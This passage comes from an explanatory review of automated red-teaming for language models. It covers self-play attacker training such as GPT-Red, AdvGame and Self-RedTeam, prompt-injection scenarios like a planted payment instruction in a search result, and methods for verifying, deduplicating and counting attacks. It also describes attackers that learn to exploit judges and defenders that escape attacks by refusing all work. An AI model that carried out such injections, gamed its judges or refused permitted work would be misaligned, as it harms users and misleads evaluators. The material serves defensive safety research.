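| Rewarded for success and for differing from earlier batches | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, one attack at a time | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, several attacks in a row, novelty of style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

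The second attacker had the highest success rate but is probably the least useful for finding weaknesses. The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower, but its attacks were much more varied. Results differed considerably between training runs.

The diversity scores also need some caution. The attacks in the third row looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their higher score. Among the attackers with generated goals, the single-attack version achieved its goal only 15% of the time, and the versions that wrote several attacks in a row only 3%. They had mostly learned to get any reply that the moderation model would flag, regardless of the goal.

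Other studies have found further problems with novelty rewards. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards based on an attacker's history encourage variety at first but become less effective as training goes on. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) rewarded attacks for being unlike a reference set. This helped overall, but when the researchers added the reward to the settings that had worked best without it, training collapsed for reasons they could not explain, and the attacker almost stopped succeeding.

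*CoFiBreak* (2026) returns to the problem that embeddings mix up an attack's method with its subject. It rewards the attacker for using more strategies from a fixed list and for varying the content in ways that don't depend on the harmful request. The attacker succeeded on 98.8% of the requests in a standard set within ten attempts, and it found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the strongest alternative. But because the list doesn't change during training, the attacker gets no extra reward for inventing a kind of attack that isn't on it. Any novelty reward has a similar limit, because it can only reward differences that its measure detects.

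### A round of self-play

Self-play is another way to stop an attacker from repeating the same attack. The attacker and the target, usually called the defender in this setting, train against each other at the same time. When the defender learns to resist an attack, the attacker no longer earns a reward for it and has to find another.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red this way, with a population of defenders. Wallace and colleagues turned the ordinary tasks on which OpenAI trains its models into settings for attacks, including web browsing, email and calendar services, calls to software functions, and programming. In some scenarios the attacker has to put its instructions in an image, so it uses an image generator to make, for example, a realistic receipt with a malicious web address on it.

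One of the paper's example attacks, on an agent preparing an agenda for a children's flag-football camp, can illustrate a round of training:

1. The training system selects an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of the defenders. Here, a user has asked for the agenda as a PDF, and the defender has decided to search the web for drills.
2. The system chooses where the attack will go and what it should achieve. The attacker may rewrite one search result, and its goal is to get the PDF to tell parents to wire their fees to a stranger's account. The attacker typically sees the user's latest message and the original search result.
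3. The attacker writes drafts, tests them on the defender and revises them. It then submits one final attack, and the system discards all the test runs.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack follows the rules, for instance on format and length. An invalid attack earns zero.
5. The system inserts the attack in the search result, and the defender carries on from there.
6. The system calculates a separate reward for each side. The attacker earns its reward if the payment instruction ends up in the PDF, and the defender earns its own if it ignores the instruction and still produces a proper agenda.
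7. Reinforcement learning updates the weights of both models.

The rewards in the sixth step don't have to add up to zero. A defender that abandons its task as soon as it sees something suspicious denies the attacker a reward but doesn't earn one itself. If blocking the attack were enough to earn a reward, the defender could easily do so by refusing to work. *CoDeL* (2026), a later method for training agents against indirect injections, addresses the same problem by scoring safety and task progress separately.

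The rewards differ for other kinds of attack. In direct prompt injection, a program checks whether the defender broke a rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, and the rewards are often zero-sum. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it. The system rejects jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation, since the answer would give the user nothing new.

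Attackers also learned to exploit the checks. In one scenario, the defender's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly used ambiguous cases like this. Training encourages such attacks as much as real ones because both earn the same reward.

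### What the opponents do to the attacker

Wallace and colleagues studied the training process in smaller experiments on direct prompt injection, with a single attacker and a smaller GPT-5-series model as the defender. The attacker first made crude attempts to override the system's instructions. It later developed more complex attacks, such as imitating the defender's own reasoning so that the defender treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions.

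To check that the attacker was improving, the researchers saved copies of both models during training and tested the saved attackers against the saved defenders. Later attackers were better at breaking almost every version of the defender, including early versions they no longer trained against. The attacker had therefore kept its old skills while learning new ones. If it had only adapted to the defender's latest changes, it might have forgotten how to beat the earlier versions.

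The researchers also trained only the attacker, against a fixed defender. It became good at beating that defender but did worse than the self-play attackers against defenders it hadn't trained against, and it was more likely to settle on a few strategies.

Self-play with a single defender often led to mode collapse too. A population works better if its members resist different kinds of attack, because the attacker then has to find each one's weaknesses. In one test, the researchers trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders with fixed weights. They then tried the attacks that had worked on each defender against the other eight. Many failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender. Since none of the defenders was learning, this variety came from the differences between them.

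The final GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained against many of OpenAI's earlier models, including GPT-5.5. Most academic groups can't assemble a comparable set of models, and the best-known academic versions of self-play use a single defender.

### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, used a single model as both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, gives the model a plain request and tells it to rewrite the request as an attack. The same model then answers the attack under different instructions. Its reasoning in each role is hidden from the other role, so the defender receives the attack without the plan behind it.

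Half of the requests are harmful and half are harmless. The attacker disguises the harmful ones and makes the harmless ones look suspicious, and it wins if the defender either gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. If every request were harmful, the defender could win by refusing everything. The attacker is also rewarded for preserving each request's original intent, which keeps the mixture balanced.

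Apart from a few such additions, the game is zero-sum, so the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. This lets Liu and colleagues prove that the defender answers every prompt safely at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose a refusal always scores zero and an unsafe answer scores less than zero. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely, the attacker could use that prompt every time, and the defender's score would be negative. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so this can't be an equilibrium.

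The theorem guarantees safe answers only as judged by the reward model, so an answer that wrongly gets a good score counts as safe. The guarantee also requires an attacker that could use any prompt, whereas a real attacker can keep missing a whole class of them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, and they offer the theorem mainly as a reason to train both the attacker and the model.

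They trained five models from the Qwen and Llama families. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the success rate of attacks from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, fell from 74% to 37%. Attacks that adapt to the model also succeeded less often. PAIR's success rate fell from 22% to 11%, and the rate for X-Teaming, in which agents plan an attack over several messages, fell from 76% to 66%. The improvement against X-Teaming may be smaller because each attack in training was a single message.

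Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to sort the attackers' attacks into 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks from self-play. However, the self-play version without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks, so training against a defender that is also learning isn't always enough to prevent mode collapse.

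### Two models with different aims

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object to both the shared model and the zero-sum reward. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe to use as a defender. Training one set of weights for two opposing roles can also carry behavior from one role into the other, for example by teaching the attacker to refuse. Their method, AdvGame, therefore uses two separate models.

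AdvGame avoids a zero-sum reward because it makes the attacker's job too easy. If the attacker wins whenever the defender gives a bad answer, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a proper refusal. The defender then learns little about real attacks. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender gives a coherent answer of the wrong type for the request. On a harmful request, the attacker is rewarded if the defender complies. On a harmless one, it is rewarded if the defender deflects, which means steering the user towards safe information on a related subject. An attack that changes the meaning of the original request always ranks below one that preserves it.

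AdvGame also has its judge compare outputs instead of scoring them, because language models are unreliable at scoring a single answer but better at choosing between two. The attacker therefore writes two attacks, and the defender gives two answers to each.

Paulus and colleagues tested both methods on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
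|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, prepared attacks | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| DAN ("Do Anything Now" prompts) | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6% | 22.0% | 1.2% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

AdvGame did much better on every test except GCG, whose attacks contain strings of gibberish. AdvGame's attacker generates only readable text, so the defender was never trained against such strings. Paulus and colleagues left them out deliberately and suggest that a separate filter could catch them.

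The results for Llama 3.1 8B were more mixed. Attacks again succeeded less often against AdvGame on most tests, but 42.0% of the DAN prompts worked against it, compared with 32.3% for Self-RedTeam. AdvGame also answered only 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, while the original model had answered 98.8%, so some of its apparent robustness came from refusing more often.

Training the attacker contributed to these gains, but further experiments suggest that two other design choices mattered more. When Paulus and colleagues repeated the Qwen training with an attacker that learned only to write in the right format and never got better at attacking, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks still fell to 16.6%, compared with 8.5% when the attacker trained too. Replacing the judge's comparisons with scores left the rate at 30.8%. Generating the training examples with the latest weights,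 instead of the running average of recent weights used in the full method, left it at 49.5%.

### How the attacks reach the target

In Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, the defender is the model that the developer wants to improve, so each attack can contribute to the defender's training almost immediately. At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues instead finished training the attacker, GPT-Red, and then used it to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. They keep GPT-Red inside the company so that its skill at attacking doesn't end up in a product.

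GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning included these attacks alongside ordinary tasks and other safety training. A scenario might give the model the football-camp request and a search result that GPT-Red had already altered. The model's goal, like that of the defenders in self-play, is to ignore the injection and finish the user's task. Training makes whatever led to that result more likely.

For one test, Wallace and colleagues ran each attack several times against a defender and ranked the attacks by how often they worked. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. This shows whether the model can resist stronger attacks than those it trained on, although both halves come from the same attacker.

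OpenAI used earlier versions of GPT-Red to help train its models, starting with GPT-5.2, so some of the defenders that GPT-Red later trained against had already learned to resist its predecessors. This pushes each new attacker towards attacks that the previous one missed or that the defenders haven't fully learned to resist.

*PISmith* (2026) trains an attacker to evaluate defences against prompt injection. It proposes training such an attacker alongside the target during the target's safety training, so that the target would always face an attacker adapted to its latest version. The developer would then also need a different attacker to test the result, which is a drawback for measurement.

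### Reading the success rate during training

A developer running self-play can watch the attacker's success rate change from one hour to the next. It is tempting to treat a fall as evidence that the target has become more robust, but the rate depends on both models, and both are changing. Imagine saving copies of the attacker and the defender near the beginning and the end of training, then testing every combination:

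| | Early defender | Late defender |
|---|---|---|
| Early attacker | 40% | 10% |
| Late attacker | 80% | 40% |

In these invented figures, the training run is very successful. The late defender resists both attackers better than the early defender does, and the late attacker is stronger against both defenders. But during training, the early attacker faces only the early defender and the late attacker faces only the late defender, so the developer sees a 40% attack success rate at both the beginning and the end.

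A fall in the rate is equally ambiguous, because the defender may have improved or the attacker may be repeating one trick that no longer works. In the experiments by Wallace and colleagues, the attacker's success repeatedly dipped as the defender learned to resist its current strategy, then recovered when the attacker found a new one. A developer who stopped training during a dip and reported the rate would have made the defender look far more robust than it would have looked a little later, even though the defender's weights might have barely changed.

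This movement in the success rate is useful for training. Reinforcement learning needs some attempts to succeed and others to fail, because an attacker that always gets the same reward has nothing to learn from. The attacker and defender can still learn from each other when the success rate is in the middle, so developers may want to keep it there. Choosing harder scenarios or different defenders can do this, but it changes the rate again without any change in the target.

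Keeping the attacker fixed doesn't solve the problem if the target keeps training against it. Liu and colleagues trained one defender on a fixed set of attacks, and it soon resisted almost all of them, a better training record than that of a defender trained through self-play. On WildJailbreak, however, 51% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 27% against the self-play defender.

Changing the judge can also make reward charts misleading. When Paulus and colleagues replaced comparisons with scores, the training charts showed higher rewards for both the attacker and the defender, but the resulting defender was much weaker on separate tests. The two runs had used different judges to produce the charts, so the higher rewards didn't mean better performance.

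Testing saved copies of the attacker and defender against each other, as Wallace and colleagues did, separates changes in the attacker from changes in the defender. If the attacker, scenarios, budget and judge stay the same, a falling success rate against successive defenders shows that the defenders have become better at resisting that attacker. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the distribution of attacks alongside the success rate, which would show whether an attacker that still wins often has come to rely on a single type of attack.

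## What counts as a discovered attack

An attack generator's log lists candidate attacks, so a developer who counts every entry will overstate what the generator found. Suppose the generator plants a sentence in a project's instructions file. A coding agent reads the file while fixing a bug, and the log shows that the agent then deleted the backup folder. Before counting this as a discovered attack, the tester has to establish that the generator changed only what the threat model allows, that the agent deleted the folder because of the planted sentence, that the attack works when repeated, and that it exploits a weakness the tester hasn't already recorded.

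### Staying within the threat model

Checking each success against the threat model excludes those a real attacker couldn't have achieved. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated attacks on coding agents, defines a permitted attack surface for each scenario. In one set of scenarios, the attacker is the user and may send three to seven messages of up to 600 characters each. In others, the attacker controls only a marked part of a web page, a file or a tool's output, and the user's request stays fixed.

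The attacker in this study is an agent that works with files, so the researchers also had to keep it from reading or changing parts of the test. They hid the held-out cases and the judge's reference answers, and ran each attack in a fresh container. They also stored a digital fingerprint of the judge's instructions, and the program won't run if those instructions have changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, shows why such precautions are necessary. It describes early tests in which agents could read the answer key because their working folders still held the results of previous evaluations.

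Some attacks satisfy the rules but reveal nothing about the target. In the GPT-Red experiments, for example, a checking program wrongly accepted a request for a reply in Chinese as a successful attack. To remove such attacks, someone has to look at what the target did.

### What the target actually did

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the success criterion, which defines the forbidden behaviour, from the judge, which is used to detect it. Even a perfect judge can't correct for a wrong criterion. They reviewed ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test whether models would assist with banned political activities, a category in which that study had reported success rates above 80%. Only one prompt clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy prohibited, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

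Careful testers can also choose different criteria. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges, the human labellers counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked. A tester concerned only with real-world damage would not count many of those replies as harmful.

When the failure is an action, the log can show that it happened, but the cause may be unclear. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues addressed this problem in *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), which adapts a search algorithm called Go-Explore to red-teaming. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. They used it to attack GPT-4o-mini, which had tools for files, email, web access and shell commands.

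The researchers called any episode that triggered a security rule a finding. To count as a verified attack, an episode had to meet three conditions: material from an untrusted source contained an injection, a dangerous operation followed immediately, and the operation succeeded. These are some of their results:

| Search | Time limit | Findings | Verified attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra rewards for apparent attacks | 90 s | 18 | 0 |
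| Prompts aimed at dangerous tools | 90 s | 13 | 1 |
| Three agents with different strategies | 180 s | 16 | 2 |
| Three simple agents | 180 s | 7 | 3 |
| One enhanced agent | 180 s | 26 | 5 |
| Simple search, with an input filter on the target | 150 s | 10 | 6 |

The enhanced agent produced 26 findings, of which 5 were real attacks. The search that found the most real attacks had only 10 findings, so a tester who ranked these searches by findings would not have ranked it first. The numbers are small and each row comes from a single random seed, so they don't show which search is best, but they do show that an unverified count can be a poor measure of how many real attacks a search found.

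Even the stricter rule establishes only the order of events. An agent asked to free up disk space might have deleted the backup folder without the planted sentence in the instructions file. Running the same task several times without that sentence would help show whether it caused the deletion.

When the failure is harmful text, the choice of judge can change the result even more. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran Garak, a widely used open-source vulnerability scanner, against three models and collected about 23,000 replies. Garak's own judges, mostly keyword or pattern-matching rules, labelled the replies, and then Grok-4.1 labelled the same replies.

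In 22 of the 25 attack categories, the two sets of labels differed on more than 5% of replies. In six categories they differed on more than half, and in the Misleading category they differed on 97%. The researchers then used GPT-5.2 as a reference for the 22 categories. Grok-4.1 agreed with it 89% of the time and Garak's judges 72%, although Garak's judges agreed with it more often than Grok-4.1 did in four categories. GPT-5.2 agreed with a human labeller on 93% of 200 replies, and most of its errors were failed attacks that it labelled as successes.

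Erez and colleagues estimate that success rates could vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge. This probably overstates the effect on the rate, because their calculation treats every disagreement as pushing the rate the same way, when false successes and missed successes partly cancel out. These errors don't cancel out in a list of discovered attacks, because developers will try to fix faults that don't exist and leave real ones in place.

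### The arithmetic of judge errors

Two numbers describe the errors of a judge that answers yes or no. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show how these determine the rate a tester should expect to measure:

expected measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

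When attacks rarely succeed, most of the measured rate can come from the second term. Suppose 0.05% of attacks succeed, and the judge has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 0.5%. Out of 100,000 attempts, 50 succeed, and the judge flags about 47 of them. It also flags about 500 of the 99,950 failures. The measured rate is 0.55%, eleven times the true rate, and about nine in ten of the flagged attempts are failures. If the developer then halves the true rate, the measured rate falls only to 0.52%.

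Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting for this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

corrected rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With the exact error rates, the formula recovers the true 0.05%. But testers have to estimate those rates from human-labelled replies, and small errors in the estimates can change the result a lot. If the tester in this example estimated the FPR at 0.4%, the corrected rate would be 0.16%, about three times the true rate. An estimate of 0.6% would make the corrected rate negative.

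Lee and colleagues also calculate the uncertainty. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)² FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *a*² TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²,

where *r* is the measured rate, *a* the corrected rate and *n* the number of attempts. People have labelled *m*₀ failed attacks and *m*₁ successful ones. Automated testing can make *n* very large, but that shrinks only the first term. When successes are rare, *a* is close to zero and the third term almost disappears, so the precision of the result depends mainly on *m*₀.

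In the example, 1,000 labelled failures would leave a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points, nearly five times the true rate. Reducing it to half the true rate would require labelling about 90,000 failures. Reading the 547 flagged replies takes far less work and removes the false successes directly, but it can't recover real successes that the judge missed.

Missed successes are the main worry when a measured rate is close to zero. Such a rate implies a low FPR, because false successes would otherwise have raised it, but it reveals very little about the TPR. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimated that an automated judge of agents handling customer transactions caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. In one test the judge reported no failures, so the correction formula had no detections to adjust. A judge with a TPR of 20% will miss all of five independent successful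 attacks about a third of the time. To detect such misses, people also have to read some of the replies that the judge did not flag.

### Judge errors that differ between targets and attacks

A judge whose errors differ between targets can make equally vulnerable targets look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail on 50% of attacks and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's replies, but the measured attack success rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. If the judge made the same errors on every target, its measured rates would be wrong but would usually still rank the targets correctly.

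If two systems are equally safe, but the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system's replies and 90% and 30% on the second's, the second system will look much less safe. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, since it is the same for both.

Real judges make different errors on different targets. Two judges, for instance, often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for harmful compliance, an error that was rare with other models. Errors can also vary with the attack method. Attacks that contain gibberish may produce confused replies, which some judges count as successes. In one earlier study, the judge flagged replies that contained only an end-of-text marker.

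Adversarial training can change how a target refuses, so a developer who compares success rates before and after training faces the same risk. *A Coin Flip for Safety* mentions the Circuit Breakers defence, which trains models to produce meaningless text in response to unsafe content. A judge tested only on ordinary refusals might misclassify that text. The measured rate could then rise even though the target had improved, or fall because the judge had started to miss real successes.

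The remedy is to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each target and each attack method, which requires a lot of labelling. Reusing one set of estimates would reduce the labelling, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that it can make a comparison worse than leaving the results uncorrected. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so a small difference between these rates magnifies any mismatch in error rates between the targets.

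Fiedler tested this on exam questions, where the arithmetic is the same. On biology questions, one judge's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and by 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. One comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence.

Estimates from a small or unrepresentative sample can mislead in the same way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that developers adjusted until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 folders. On the full set of 54 software repositories, agreement was 51.9%.

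### Attackers that learn to fool the judge

An attacker that learns from a judge's verdicts can make the judge's errors more common. Suppose that 1% of an attacker's ordinary attacks succeed and the judge flags 95% of those successes. The attacker can also get replies that sound alarming but contain nothing harmful, and the judge flags 5% of these. The harmless replies earn a reward about five times as often as the ordinary attacks, so reinforcement learning pushes the attacker towards them. The judge hasn't changed, but its false positive rate on this attacker's attempts has risen, so an estimate made before training no longer applies.

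*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies this process in models trained to answer questions. Its predictions depend on how often a model already gives a certain kind of worthless answer and how often the judge accepts it. In the paper's set-up, if 4% of the model's answers are of that kind and the judge accepts about a tenth of them, the model gets roughly one undeserved reward per training step. Over 300 steps that makes about 300 rewards, about the scale at which training exploited a deliberately flawed judge in another of the paper's experiments. A model that almost never hits a loophole gets too few rewards from it to learn to exploit it. A judge may therefore go unexploited while one attacker trains against it and still have a loophole that another attacker would exploit.

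The resulting trick can be very simple. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a program for improving prompts found that the judge favoured certain keywords, so it rewrote the prompt to make every explanation begin with boilerplate full of them. The scores rose, although the added text was meaningless.

An attacker can also benefit from the judge's errors without any training. Best-of-N sends so many variations of a request that false successes accumulate. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 200 will flag at least one of 500 such replies about 92% of the time, if its errors are independent. GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG, uses the judge's score to improve the attack string. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested how well the judge JailJudge could tell harmful replies from harmless ones on Llama 3.1 8B. Given one of each, JailJudge scored the harmful reply higher 64% of the time for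 ordinary GCG, but only 48% of the time for GCG-REINFORCE, slightly worse than guessing.

For this audit, people labelled 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and confirmed only 22% as harmful. The researchers then multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged successes that people had confirmed. In one comparison, this adjustment moved best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least successful.

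The audit's main claim, that judges do little better than chance, applies to a difficult sample. People labelled only replies that one judge had already flagged as successful attacks, which left out most of the obvious refusals that other judges would have classified correctly. The sample is good for checking whether flagged successes are real, but it exaggerates how often judges are wrong overall and can't show how many successes they miss.

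Adding more judges helps only partly, because they tend to make the same mistakes. When three of the judges in the audit were wrong about a reply, the fourth was usually wrong too. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote of three language models was slightly less accurate than the best of the three. It helps more to collect several flagged successes for the same request before counting it as broken. It also helps more to leave the final verdict to people, or to a program that checks the target's actions, so that the attacker has had no chance to learn from whoever or whatever gives the verdict. The defence should not rely on the attacker's judge either, or both the attack and the defence may inherit its errors.

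### Repeating a single attack

A language model's output is partly random, so an attack that works once may fail the next time. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* by running each of 384 attacks 50 times. GPT-4o generated the attacks, served as the target and judged the results. Many attacks hardly ever worked, while a smaller group succeeded much more often.

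The researchers call the success rate of a single attack its discoverability. Trying every attack once gives a fair estimate of the average success rate but hides the differences between attacks. An attack generator whose attacks all work 10% of the time has the same average as one in which a tenth of the attacks always work and the rest never do, but only the second produces attacks that an attacker can rely on.

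A single try also makes it hard to tell strong attacks from weak ones that succeeded by chance. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 attacks that each work 1% of the time and 10 that each work 80% of the time. If the tester tries each attack once, about 18 will succeed, and about 10 of those will be weak. If the tester runs those 18 again, the weak ones will probably all fail, and about six of the eight strong ones will succeed. The tester should exclude the original success when estimating an attack's success rate, because the attack was selected for having succeeded.

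An attack that fails 50 times in a row could still have a success rate of nearly 6%. Repeating the attack also doesn't correct for a judge that consistently misclassifies a certain kind of refusal, since the judge may make the same mistake all 50 times.

How reliable an attack must be depends on why the tester is counting. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, which pays outside researchers for reporting problems, accepts attacks that hijack an agent only if they work at least 50% of the time. This threshold makes reports easier to confirm, but it would be a poor test of whether a weakness exists, because an attacker who can email a million people may need a success rate of only 1%. When counting weaknesses, it makes more sense to include unreliable attacks and record how often each one works.

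An attack that is easy to repeat can also be hard to find again. Bhatt and colleagues ran one version of their search with five random seeds and got 16, 0, 1, 4 and 2 findings. A second tester using the same method and budget might therefore have found nothing.

### When two attacks are the same

Removing duplicates can greatly reduce a count. Bhatt and colleagues ran 100 agents in parallel and found 54 verified attacks, but these belonged to only four types. About 20 agents were enough to find all four.

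The easiest way to detect duplicates is to compare the texts of the attacks. This works for near-copies, such as the "invisible" questions in the Perez project. But two attacks that look completely different may exploit the same flaw, and small changes in wording can matter a great deal. Freenor and colleagues found pairs of attacks with very similar meanings and very different success rates, so a tester who kept only one attack from such a pair might discard the more successful one.

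Sorting attacks by style, such as role play or false authority, makes the results easier to read but doesn't show which weakness in the target each attack exploits. Role play might work because the target applies its policy less strictly to fiction, or because a long story makes the forbidden request harder to recognise. These are separate problems that may need separate fixes. Conversely, a false claim of authority in an email and another on a web page may exploit the same weakness, which is that the agent never checks who is giving the instruction.

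A better rule is to group attacks by their cause, but this requires explaining why each attack works, and the explanation may be wrong. One way to test it is to remove the supposed cause from the target and run the attacks again. If a single patch stops two attacks, they may well share a weakness. But the patch has to be narrow, because one that makes an agent refuse every request will stop all attacks, even if their causes differ. A filter that blocks a single phrase is too narrow, and may stop one attack but not a trivial variation of it.

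### Counting reusable explanations

Mao and colleagues tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each with three language models and three sets of scenarios, for a total of 18 settings. Their search records what they call vulnerability concepts rather than a list of successful prompts. Each concept states how the attack works, what condition makes it possible and what evidence would prove the explanation wrong. In one example, an agent carries out a privileged action because somebody claims to own the resource. The condition is that nothing else checks for authorization. Evidence that the agent verified ownership would count against the explanation.

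The attacking agent has to write down its explanation before it designs the attack, so it can't make one up afterwards to fit a success. Another agent then reads the record of what the target did and marks the explanation as confirmed, falsified or inconclusive. A concept counts only if it has at least three confirmations, including one from a successful attack, and if

(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6.

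A concept with three confirmations and one falsification passes with a score of 0.67. With two falsifications its score is 0.57, and it fails.

The search produced 117 concepts, which the researchers grouped into eight families, including claimed authorization, harm split across several innocent-looking steps, and fictional reframing. Similarity of wording would have been a poor way to find these families, because descriptions of concepts in the same family were only slightly more alike than those in different families. Their average similarities were 0.281 and 0.218, on a scale where identical descriptions score 1.

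To test whether the concepts described reusable weaknesses, the researchers froze them and applied them to scenarios the search had not used. For each scenario, a model chose a concept and wrote one attack, without feedback or a second try. These attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the strongest alternative search method, but the alternatives had used a different model to write their attacks during the search. In a smaller comparison with the same model, the concepts tied with the best alternative on one set of scenarios and did better on the other two. On one set of scenarios, the attacks published with the benchmark did slightly better than the concept-based attacks.

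Success during the search poorly predicted success on unseen scenarios. In one setting, the researchers removed the agent that periodically reviews the concepts for problems such as judge exploitation. The success rate during the search fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but the rate on unseen scenarios fell by 17.8 percentage points.

The researchers also wrote one patch for each family, aimed at the condition that made its attacks possible, such as a patch that checks authorization before a privileged action. In test scenarios covering seven of the families, the patches lowered each family's attack success rate by an average of 36 percentage points. But after patching, the success rates for fictional reframing and false signals of trust were still about 33 points higher than for the other five families. Those two patches may have been poor, or each of the two families may contain more than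 one weakness. To show that the families are separate, a tester would also have to check that the patch for one leaves attacks from the others working.

The 117 concepts and 8 families are totals across 18 settings, not counts of weaknesses in any one target. Each setting was searched separately, so the 117 concepts include similar explanations found in different targets. Claimed authorization alone appeared in 15 settings. Settings averaged 6.5 concepts from 3.6 families, so two testers could report counts that differ by almost a factor of two for the same verified attacks on the same agent, if one counted concepts and the other counted families.

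## How to turn discoveries into a rate

A longer search usually finds more, so a count of successes or weaknesses means little until testers divide it by the amount of searching. They do this in different ways, which can give rates that vary several-fold for the same test.

### Five measures from one log

Suppose an attack generator makes 20 attempts in each of 100 scenarios, using one query to the target per attempt. The tester verifies 60 successes among the 2,000 attempts. They all occur in 12 scenarios, which have 14, 12, 9, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 successes. The tester traces the successes to five distinct weaknesses, which account for 40, 12, 6, 1 and 1 of them. Successes in real logs are often distributed just as unevenly.

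| Measure | Question | Result in this log |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | How often does a single attack work? | 60 / 2,000 = 3% |
| ASR@20 | What share of scenarios can the attacker break within 20 attempts? | 12 / 100 = 12% |
| Discovery rate | How many distinct weaknesses does a given budget uncover? | 5 / 2,000 = 2.5 per 1,000 queries |
| Budget to first success | How soon does the attacker get in? | Median of 4.7 attempts in the 12 broken scenarios, more than 20 across all 100 |
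| Recall of planted flaws | What share of the flaws known to be there did the search find? | Unknown, unless the developer planted some |

The success rate per attempt suits a threat model in which attackers try once and move on, as in a mass mailing. ASR@20 suits an attacker who has one specific goal and can keep trying. The discovery rate is more useful to a developer who has to fix the weaknesses. If the developer fixes the most common weakness in this log, the success rate per attempt falls from 3% to 1%, but four of the five weaknesses remain.

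To work out the budget to first success, the tester can average over every order in which the attempts might have come, provided that no attempt built on an earlier one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, give the formula. If *c* of a scenario's *n* attempts succeeded, the first success comes on average at attempt

(*n* + 1) / (*c* + 1).

A scenario with four successes in 20 attempts therefore takes 4.2 attempts to break on average. The median for the 12 broken scenarios is 4.7, but this leaves out the 88 that the attacker never broke. Zhang and colleagues also report the median for broken cases only, which is common and can mislead. If the developer fixes the four scenarios in which just one attempt worked, the median for the remaining eight falls to 3.1, so the target appears to break sooner even though it has improved. Reporting the share of unbroken scenarios next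 to the median avoids this.

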